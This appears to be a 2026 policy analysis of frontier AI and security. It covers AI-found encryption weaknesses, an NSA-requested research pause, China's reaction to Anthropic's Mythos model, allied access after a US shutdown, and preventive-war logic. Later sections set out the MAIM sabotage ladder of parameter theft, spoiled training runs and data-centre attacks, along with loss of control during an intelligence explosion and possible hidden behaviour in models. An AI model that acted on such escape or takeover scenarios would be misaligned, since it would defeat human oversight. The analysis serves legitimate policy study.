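| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish a joint statement | Both companies |
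| 8 December | The NSA pushes back on the reports | The NSA |

The November papers and the secret findings are separate. Anthropic's papers concern the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to resist future quantum computers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) notes that the new attack would need quantum machines of "astronomical proportions". The secret findings affect some of the encryption in use today. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) says that the two companies' researchers found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The statement adds that the post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat from them.

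Nobody has named the affected algorithms. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the discoveries break a standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Faisal reports that two people told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, which protects much of the web, was safe. VandeHei's sources said the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

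The official warnings also gave different impressions. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes an NSA notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", while the joint notice from the three agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, because the NSA protects information that must stay secret for decades, so an attack that becomes practical in ten years is already a serious problem for it. Bitcoin investors had no way to tell which notice applied to them, and the currency lost more than a fifth of its value, according to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026).

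### Did the NSA ask for a pause, and should it have?

The evidence that the NSA requested the pause is fairly good. Several outlets heard about the request from their own sources, and OpenAI's Altman told a podcast on 6 December that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the agency's objection to the coverage. But a pause in one field of mathematics would slow AI as a whole very little, so the NSA could deny slowing AI and still have made the request.

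The reported request was to stop the work, and then to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. The NSA is also considering lasting rules, according to Geo News. Under these rules, researchers would need security clearances, commercial models would give customers less help with code-breaking, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

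The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and build on it, and no one can steal a proof that hasn't been written. A pause also gives banks and governments time to change their encryption before details leak. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the date for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

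A pause does not stop a rival from finding the weakness independently. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort was doomed because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published her essay the day after the Times story. She supports careful disclosure and coordination with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research, because users can trust an algorithm only after many people have tried to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly accepted a restriction in private, but their public statement cited her and in effect argued against it.

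The evidence supports Soghoian about the future more than about the past. Secrecy over mathematics held for years when few outsiders worked on it. In the 1970s IBM found a powerful code-breaking method, differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it only around 1990. GCHQ's Clifford Cocks had the idea behind RSA encryption in 1973, four years before three researchers at MIT found it. In 2026, however, two American companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and one of Reuters' sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The same source said Anthropic's pause had lost nearly two months. Anthropic's general models kept improving, so China did not gain two months overall, but American defenders lost time they could have used to learn which algorithms to replace first.

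The right to a first look is harder to defend than the pause. The VEP deals with flaws that a maker can patch, and it gives civilian departments a vote. A private channel from the companies to the NSA might give those departments no vote. Wheatley quotes Soghoian's complaint that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA, and the agency's record supports him. In the 1970s the NSA helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard against the method IBM had found, but it also favoured a key short enough to guess. Decades later, leaked documents strengthened suspicions of a back door in a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, and NIST withdrew it. One remedy would be to send AI findings about encryption to the VEP's board, with a deadline after which users must be told which algorithms to abandon.

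### The precedent of 1977 to 1981

The NSA has tried to review outsiders' cryptography before. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners could break arms export law. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford could more easily defend a tenured professor than a student. In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, including one by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, and withdrew both orders after protests.

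The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education convened a study group at his request, and in February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Review never became compulsory. Open research grew quickly, and the first of the annual Crypto conferences took place that summer.

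Both episodes began with informal pressure and a doubtful legal basis, but the NSA's position has changed. In 1977 it was years ahead of the universities and had little power over professors who wanted to publish. Now a few companies own the models and computing power, employ the researchers under contract and depend on the US government's goodwill, so a request can stop work within weeks. But the agency may be only months ahead of foreign researchers. Much of the harm from new rules would fall on foreign staff. One of Reuters' sources warned that some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if officials classify it.

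### Laboratories as targets

A laboratory that holds a much stronger model, or a secret about encryption, becomes one of a foreign service's most valuable targets. The most valuable thing to steal is the model's parameters, which a thief could run without the safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days and is easier to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025.

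Such limits don't protect ideas, because something like a new attack on an encryption algorithm might fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. The engineer had ordinary staff access and didn't need to hack anything. The case makes the NSA's interest in security clearances easier to understand, although Edward Snowden had a clearance when he leaked the agency's secrets in 2013.

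The companies have strong reasons to protect their work, but few could keep out a determined state on their own. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's parameters and judged that stopping the most capable states would probably require help from the security agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in December that they had tightened security around their strongest models and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish exact discovery dates, which would help a rival judge how strong a model each discovery needed.

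### Laboratories as partners

The services also need the AI laboratories. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill to attack-test the strongest models. Testing also shows the NSA what a model can do against foreign systems, weeks before anyone else can buy it. The government has not published the rules for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a model to find new flaws during a review, or whether it must submit those flaws to the VEP.

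The US government has also begun to share information with AI companies. On 8 December the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American companies top-secret intelligence and analysis of China's AI work to help them keep their lead. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that this appears to break with a long-standing policy against giving private firms foreign trade secrets for competitive advantage.

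Warning a company that foreign spies are recruiting its staff is ordinary counter-intelligence and raises no such problem. Sharing analysis of how a Chinese developer trains its models is different, because it can save an American developer months of failed experiments. The old policy also let American officials claim that they spied for national security while China spied for its companies. The briefings weaken that claim, which was central to the 2015 agreement in which Presidents Obama and Xi renounced cyber theft for commercial gain.

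The briefings could also make the companies race harder, as the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead made the United States do in the 1950s. A developer that is told in secret that China is catching up has reason to hurry, and outside researchers cannot check the analysis. Accurate news that a rival is far behind could ease the pressure to race, but an agency whose purpose is to preserve an American lead has less reason to share it.

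## How do rival and allied states respond?

In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the officials refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, a form of unofficial talks that often prepares the way for formal ones. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying a New York Times story, reports that the exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

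The request for the model is hard to interpret, because a state might want it to repair its own software or to attack someone else's. Chinese officials found it similarly hard to interpret Anthropic's decision to share Mythos Preview mainly with American companies.

### From grudging esteem to "cyber nuclear weapon"

The first Chinese commentary was fairly friendly. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found "slightly-grudging esteem" and little doubt about the model's abilities, although some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of the decision to withhold the model. Its subsidiary Founder Park was more cynical, remarking that "collecting protection money makes money too". It also warned Chinese developers not to assume that they would soon catch up, since nobody can distil a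 model that isn't on sale. Moonshot caught up by October, but American companies were selling strong models again by then, so Founder Park's warning has not been properly tested.

Project Glasswing made the software that China shares with the rest of the world safer, but it left China's own products more exposed. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software as foreign ones. Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC complained about Glasswing because they feared that its members would repair this software first while Chinese companies had to find the flaws alone. However, once a maintainer publishes a repair, users in China can install it like anyone else. The greater risk was to Chinese products such as the Kylin operating system. No Glasswing partner was searching these for flaws on behalf of their makers, and an American agency with Mythos could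 search them for ways in.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, centred a speech in Beijing on 24 June on this fear. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans can see flaws in Chinese systems that the Chinese cannot. According to Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that already works as a strategic deterrent. He then presented Tulongfeng, a flaw-finding tool he called "China's version of Mythos", and a second tool for automated defence.

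360 claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The authorities may not have checked the rest. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Reuters could not verify any of the figures. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic capability. He said 360 makes up the difference by combining weaker models with expert knowledge, databases of known flaws and automated tools. This is plausible for finding flaws, where many attempts can partly replace skill. But 360's claims are weak evidence of "Mythos-equivalent capabilities", because nobody outside the company has compared Tulongfeng and Mythos on the same software.

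The company also copied Anthropic's method of release. It offered its tools first to Chinese software makers and operators of essential services. Zhou compared the arrangement to Glasswing. Kylin and the chipmakers Phytium and Hygon were among the first members.

### What Beijing did

By August, Chinese officials privately saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented that China could not have it even for ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The clearest public statement came on 13 September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. In an article in the journal of China's internet regulator, Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious risk to essential Chinese systems (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).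 He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

Beijing's actions were more cautious than its language.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June | Export controls on two American rare-earth companies | Adopted, in reply to a Pentagon blacklist |
| June to July | Limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology | Discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai |
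| August | Sanctions on American AI companies, or adding them to a restricted list | Drafted in case Washington acted first |
| 16 October | Registration before exporting certain AI technologies | In force at once |
| 16 October | Bans or licences for 23 AI technologies | Proposed, with comments open until 15 November |

Sanctions on Anthropic would be mostly symbolic, because the company doesn't operate in China. Some Chinese companies were cutting ties with it anyway. Starting on 10 July, Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

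The most substantial measure, the October proposal, would ban the export of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology that helps find software flaws. According to Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the commerce ministry says the rules depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence, but selling its answers over the internet would not. Open-source releases would get a licence automatically.

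Until China issues its final rules, exporters must register any sale of the listed technologies, any licence for foreign use and any foreign takeover of the technologies' owner. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires them to name the recipient, purpose and expected price. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

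The American directive of June had stopped foreigners from using a model. Beijing's proposal would still let foreigners pay to use Chinese models but would control the transfer of the models themselves, which suits a country whose developers are winning foreign customers with low prices. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) connects the proposal to Chinese worries about Mythos, and the clauses on hacking tools are consistent with that explanation. But the same revision covers gene therapies and solar panels, so Beijing was also strengthening its general position in the trade dispute. Days later, it protested against an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes a ministry's promise to take "all necessary measures" in response.

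### Is this a security dilemma?

A security dilemma arises when one state takes a step to protect itself and a rival arms itself in reply because it can't tell whether the step is defensive. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. A model that finds software flaws meets the first condition almost perfectly, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. The second condition probably holds for now, because so many known flaws remain unpatched.

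In a security dilemma, Chinese leaders would treat Glasswing as a threat and build something similar, and Americans would then treat the Chinese version as a threat. All of this has happened to some extent. Zhou's tools are a direct imitation, and he described flaw-finding AI as an asset for attack as well as defence. *China's own Mythos is coming*, in the Financial Times, makes the American case that Western cyber security "depends on maximising the US lead over China in AI". Chinese law also gives Americans reason to worry. Since 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so the state may learn of a flaw before users have a fix.

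Self-interest explains some of the same behaviour. Zhou was launching products, and Caijing labels its article as company publicity. Chen's ministry gains importance from foreign threats, and he listed political rumour and hostile propaganda first among the dangers, ahead of hacking. In his article, as excerpted in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he also complains that other countries use "national security" as a pretext for holding back their rivals' technology. China's drive to make its own chips and software was well under way before Mythos existed.

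Some of the fear here is accurate, although the dilemma also assumes that each side misjudges the other's intentions. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and reportedly has Mythos, while American officials have long accused China of hacking essential services in the United States. Anthropic's announcement called the release defensive but also called for a "decisive lead" for the United States and its allies. In September, China's foreign ministry responded to a further call by Amodei for Washington to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Given these calls, Chinese officials have little reason to believe that the release was purely defensive.

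The security dilemma therefore explains the alarm better than the policies. Reassurance could help with the part of the alarm that rests on misjudgement. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-linked account asked in August for a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", but flaw-finding models belong in both categories.

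### What the June shutdown taught allies

Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos through Glasswing when the Commerce Department issued its directive on 12 June. The directive made no exception for allies. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reports that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. The interruption was short, but it showed allied governments that a dispute in Washington about one company's safeguards could cut off a tool their hospitals or banks relied on.

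South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. Days after the directive, Sung Kim, whose start-up Upstage builds such models, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Kim's company would benefit from that policy, but the shutdown made the argument easier to accept. Japan suggested it might ask OpenAI for help with its cyber defences.

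Britain had secured access in April because its AI Security Institute's tests were useful. The EU's cybersecurity agency was due to join less than two weeks before the directive. The EU also has its own developer, the French company Mistral. Triolo listed Mistral and Canada's Cohere among the suppliers that governments would now consider.

The table compares the options for an allied government that wants a strong model for defending its networks.

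| Option | Cost | Delay | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain for the best American model | High price, plus whatever the ally offers in return | Weeks, if Washington agrees | Washington or the developer |
| Add a second American supplier | A second contract and some duplicated work | Weeks | Washington |
| Build a domestic model | Highest, for chips, power and staff | Years to approach the frontier, if it ever does | Countries that supply the chips |
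| Run a Chinese open-weight model | Low | Four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking | Nobody for a copy already downloaded, Beijing for the next version |

A second American supplier protects an ally if one company fails or falls out with the White House, but not if the US government restricts all American suppliers. This weakness in Japan's idea became clear within two weeks, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Domestic models offer more independence, but only a few countries could afford to build one near the frontier, and it would still run on imported chips.

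Chinese models are much cheaper. Gordon lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50. But DeepSeek's V4 performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla found far fewer Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6 than with Mythos Preview. A defender who chooses a weaker model to save money may miss many flaws that an attacker with a stronger model could find.

Chinese developers quickly used the shutdown to promote their models. Z.ai, whose shares rose by over 30% on the Monday after the directive, announced that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". But at about that time, Chinese officials were talking with Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*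 (2026). A downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides, but it becomes outdated within months. A government that needs the next version then depends on China much as it had depended on the United States.

An ally that runs a Chinese open model on isolated machines can stop it from sending data to China. But the ally cannot yet inspect the model's parameters well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, and Washington might object to Chinese AI in systems that hold shared secrets. The best hedge for most allies is therefore probably to use American models for the hardest work, keep a tested open model in reserve, and have software that can switch between them. The reserve model would be worse, but it may be good enough for an 18-day interruption.

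The Stimson Center predicted in June that countries worried about American control would probably turn to Chinese AI, but there is little evidence of this so far. Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, in the week of the shutdown. However, they had already overtaken American models in demand there before then, and low prices explain their lead better than the directive does.

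### Which states have something to bargain with?

States that supply the AI industry can ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory used with them. The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about making a custom AI chip. Such a deal would give South Korea a direct connection to a developer whose best model it wants.

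Withholding chips would work slowly, though, and would cost the suppliers money. If South Korea stopped selling memory, American data centres would keep running on what they had already installed, while Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their best customers. Washington can cut off access to a model in an evening. It also has leverage over these suppliers, since ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. The threat to withhold supplies is therefore more useful in a negotiation about next year's access than in a crisis.

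Energy and data centres could matter more as computing power becomes scarce. Anthropic had to ration Fable 5 in June, and a country with cheap electricity and quick building permits can offer developers the capacity they need. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2025 to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. But the American chips in such a campus need export licences, so Washington has a veto. The host gains bargaining power once a developer has moved much of its work there and would find it expensive to leave.

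Britain's testing skill is the cheapest of these assets and the only one that has visibly worked in the short time a capability jump allows. Extensive intelligence sharing with the United States probably also helped Britain get early access. The testing skill would lose value if developers could get equally trusted tests in their own country. China has leverage through rare earths, which it was already using in June. Most countries have none of these assets, so the developer and the US government set the terms of their access.

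### Does denial slow rivals or speed up their self-reliance?

The best evidence that denying rivals access to technology slows them concerns chips. Reuters credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. Zhou's admission of a 20% to 30% gap carries some weight because he was trying to persuade his audience that 360 had matched Mythos. The IDC analysts expected China's exclusion from Glasswing to widen the gap in advanced work on zero-day flaws.

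The best evidence for the opposite view is DeepSeek's change in funding. The company had relied entirely on the wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, until it raised $7.4 billion within a few months of the Mythos announcement. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told Yang and colleagues that the model had prompted the decision to raise money. A Chinese trade newspaper, China Electronics News (2026), had predicted in April that Mythos would speed up the domestic security industry's move to AI. However, Liang might have sought the money even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, because a strong rival is a reason to invest whether or not its product is available. The fundraising is therefore better evidence that the jump in capability spurred Chinese effort than that the restriction on access did.

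Moonshot must have been working on its model for some time, so neither the fundraising nor 360's tools can explain why it matched Mythos 5 by October. Withholding Mythos Preview did not hold China back for long, but it may have delayed Chinese developers by a few months, which is useful if defenders are patching quickly.

Suppose that denying a rival access to a model sets it back two months but frightens it into investing more, so that it progresses 10% faster from then on. It would regain 1.2 months of ordinary progress a year and make up the loss after 20 months. After that, it would be further ahead than if it had been given access. These numbers are invented, but they show how denial can slow a rival at first and help it later. Denial makes most sense for a danger that defenders can fix during the delay, and least sense as a way to keep a permanent lead.

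Chip controls are harder to overcome with money, because DeepSeek cannot freely spend its $7.4 billion on the best American chips. They also give China a lasting reason to build its own complete supply chain, which would permanently end Washington's leverage over chips. The case for denying access to allies is weaker, because Washington was not trying to slow them. Every ally that builds its own model or adopts a Chinese one leaves American developers with fewer customers and Washington with less influence.

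## Could a large lead provoke sabotage or war?

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may attack while it still has a chance of winning, even though both would be better off at peace. This can happen because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its power later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. James Fearon set out the logic in 1995 and Robert Powell developed it in 2006. Sabotage or an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called preventive action.

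### Why a peaceful deal can fail

Suppose a declining state and a rising state share a prize worth 1 in each of two years. If they fight today, the winner takes the prize in both years. The declining state has a 0.7 probability of winning, and fighting does 0.2 worth of damage to each side, so the declining state expects to get 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 from fighting.

To avoid war, the rising state can give up all of this year's prize, which is worth 1, and promise a share of next year's. The declining state can count on that share only up to what it could get by fighting next year, because its rival will have no reason to give more. If its chance of winning next year is 0.5, fighting then would be worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so a deal can give it up to 1.3, which is better than the 1.2 it expects from fighting now. If its chance falls to 0.1, fighting next year would leave it worse off than not fighting,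 so the rising state could safely offer it nothing that year. The most a deal can give it is then 1, and it attacks now. Peace breaks down once the declining state's chance of winning next year is below 0.4.

War leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. It is worth 1.2 to the declining state and 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the rising one, a total of 1.6, while peace would give them 2 to share. Both would prefer a split of 1.3 and 0.7, but the rising state would have to hand over 0.3 next year, when nobody could force it to. The two sides can therefore fight even if they know everything about each other's strength.

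Doubt about whether the shift will happen makes war less likely. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning might stay at 0.7 next year, and that it could then count on a share of 0.5. It attacks only if it thinks the fall to 0.1 is more than 60% likely.

Most writing on AI describes China as the declining state, falling further behind the United States. But the United States can also be in decline relative to China if Chinese developers are catching up, as they have been. It therefore has a motive for preventive action too, and its controls on chip exports are a mild example of such action.

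### Does the argument fit AI today?

For a preventive attack to make sense, a state's leaders must

- expect a large shift in power
- believe that it is near
- have a way to stop it
- have no reassurance from the rival that they can believe.

A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

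Present leads are too short to threaten a shift of that size. Moonshot took about four months to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lead lets a model manage tasks 1.8 times as long, which would be very unlikely to decide a war. Wildeford and Delaney made a similar point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which put China about six months behind. A reader pointed out in reply that a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability if progress accelerates. With a doubling time of one month, a four-month lead would let a model manage tasks 16 times as long. METR has evidence that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is a small step in that direction.

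Some people believe that the shift is near. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and Chinese analysts can read that statement too. But Beijing's known reactions to Mythos were export rules, draft sanctions and support for its own developers. A government that expected to be subjugated within a year or two would probably do more, although outsiders would not see covert sabotage.

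A follower that can catch up in four months also has better options than attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare, and four months is little time to prepare even a much simpler operation. Stealing the leader's model parameters would bring the follower nearly level without destroying anything.

Of the conditions for conflict, a lack of reassurance is the closest to being met. Anthropic's call for a "decisive lead" and the Pentagon's dispute with the company over limits on military use give Chinese leaders little reason for trust. The main obstacle to preventive war for now is that leads are small, but they could grow faster than diplomats can build trust.

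### Would one step ahead be decisive?

The case for attack is strongest if the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would provide one. In their example, a state with level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If a decisive advantage requires a wide gap, the rival has time to narrow it by copying, theft or sabotage.

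New weapons also take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier work suggesting that armies are slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military power. A better drone design matters little until factories have built the drones in large numbers, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

A decisive advantage is even harder to gain over a nuclear-armed rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a state has such an advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one weapon survives. To reduce that chance to 5%, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each weapon.

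Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe ways AI might clear that bar. It might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. A cyberattack on the rival's command system is especially troubling because it could disable many weapons at once, so the failures in the calculation would no longer be independent. They argue more generally that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so its owner need not know in advance which weapon would prove decisive.

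An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, could open a wide gap before a rival had time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system. That risk is a good reason for the leader not to try it, but the follower would be in danger whether or not the leader kept control. The doubts about a decisive advantage are therefore a strong argument against war over the next model or two, but a much weaker one against war over fully automated AI research.

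### What the atomic monopoly was worth

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. American officials knew it would end, and some people wanted to act before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell mostly urged the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, though Hendrycks and his co-authors cite him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

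The United States lacked the means to win such a war easily. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a military review estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Officials also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many Americans found the idea of such a war abhorrent. NSC 68, a major policy paper, repeated that objection in 1950 and also doubted that an attack would succeed.

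The monopoly did not help the United States much in negotiations either. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped in September 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more flexible, but they conceded almost nothing. Moscow then rejected the American plan for international control, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, though these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift supplied the city with food and coal until the Soviets lifted the blockade. Fear of the bomb may have stopped Stalin from shooting at the aircraft, so the monopoly may have been more useful for deterring war than for winning concessions.

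A lead in AI would differ from the early American lead in atomic weapons in several ways. The United States had to build bombs one at a time, but an AI developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow and use them to design other weapons. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas everybody knew what an atomic bomb did. The Soviet Union could spy on American laboratories but had no practical way to destroy them, while China could attack American data centres with hackers or missiles. An attack would also be far more dangerous now, because both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

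The roles also differ. In the 1940s the leader, the United States, considered attacking because it was about to lose its advantage. The Soviet Union spied and built its own bomb, and Chinese AI developers have responded to American leads in roughly the same way. The case is useful evidence that a country can be the only one with the bomb for a few years and still get little obedience from others. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that might keep widening its owner's lead.

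### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to resort to sabotage, and they want to turn that expectation into a source of stability. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works as follows:

1. A state starts an AI project that could let it dominate its rivals, or that it could lose control of. Either result would threaten the rivals' survival.
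2. The rivals discover the project by spying on it.
3. They threaten to disable it, and do so if the state carries on.
4. Because every state expects this response, none makes an all-out bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully autonomous AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion", as the most worrying project. Its hypothetical example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

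The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, on which a state starts low and climbs only if it has to.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' internal messages, hacking staff phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model parameters, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
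| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that MAIM is already the default, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage, but that states must maintain it. They recommend that states agree on what each rung of escalation means, prepare better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. States should also let rivals inspect the centres, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers, and should avoid fortifying their AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

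The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate after any attack. MAIM relies on prevention instead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and objects to critics who judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. In the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other if the game is played only once. This gives some support to the claim that sabotage would come naturally, but not to the claim that it would keep the peace.

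### Could a state see the danger in time?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites and spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A state might also miss a breakthrough because it came too quickly, or because it came in one of a dozen laboratories that the state was not watching closely. A spy who learns how close a rival is may also learn how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

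False alarms are a serious danger even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. If a government attacked every flagged project, about two out of three attacks would hit a harmless one. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 1%, fewer than one in five attacks would.

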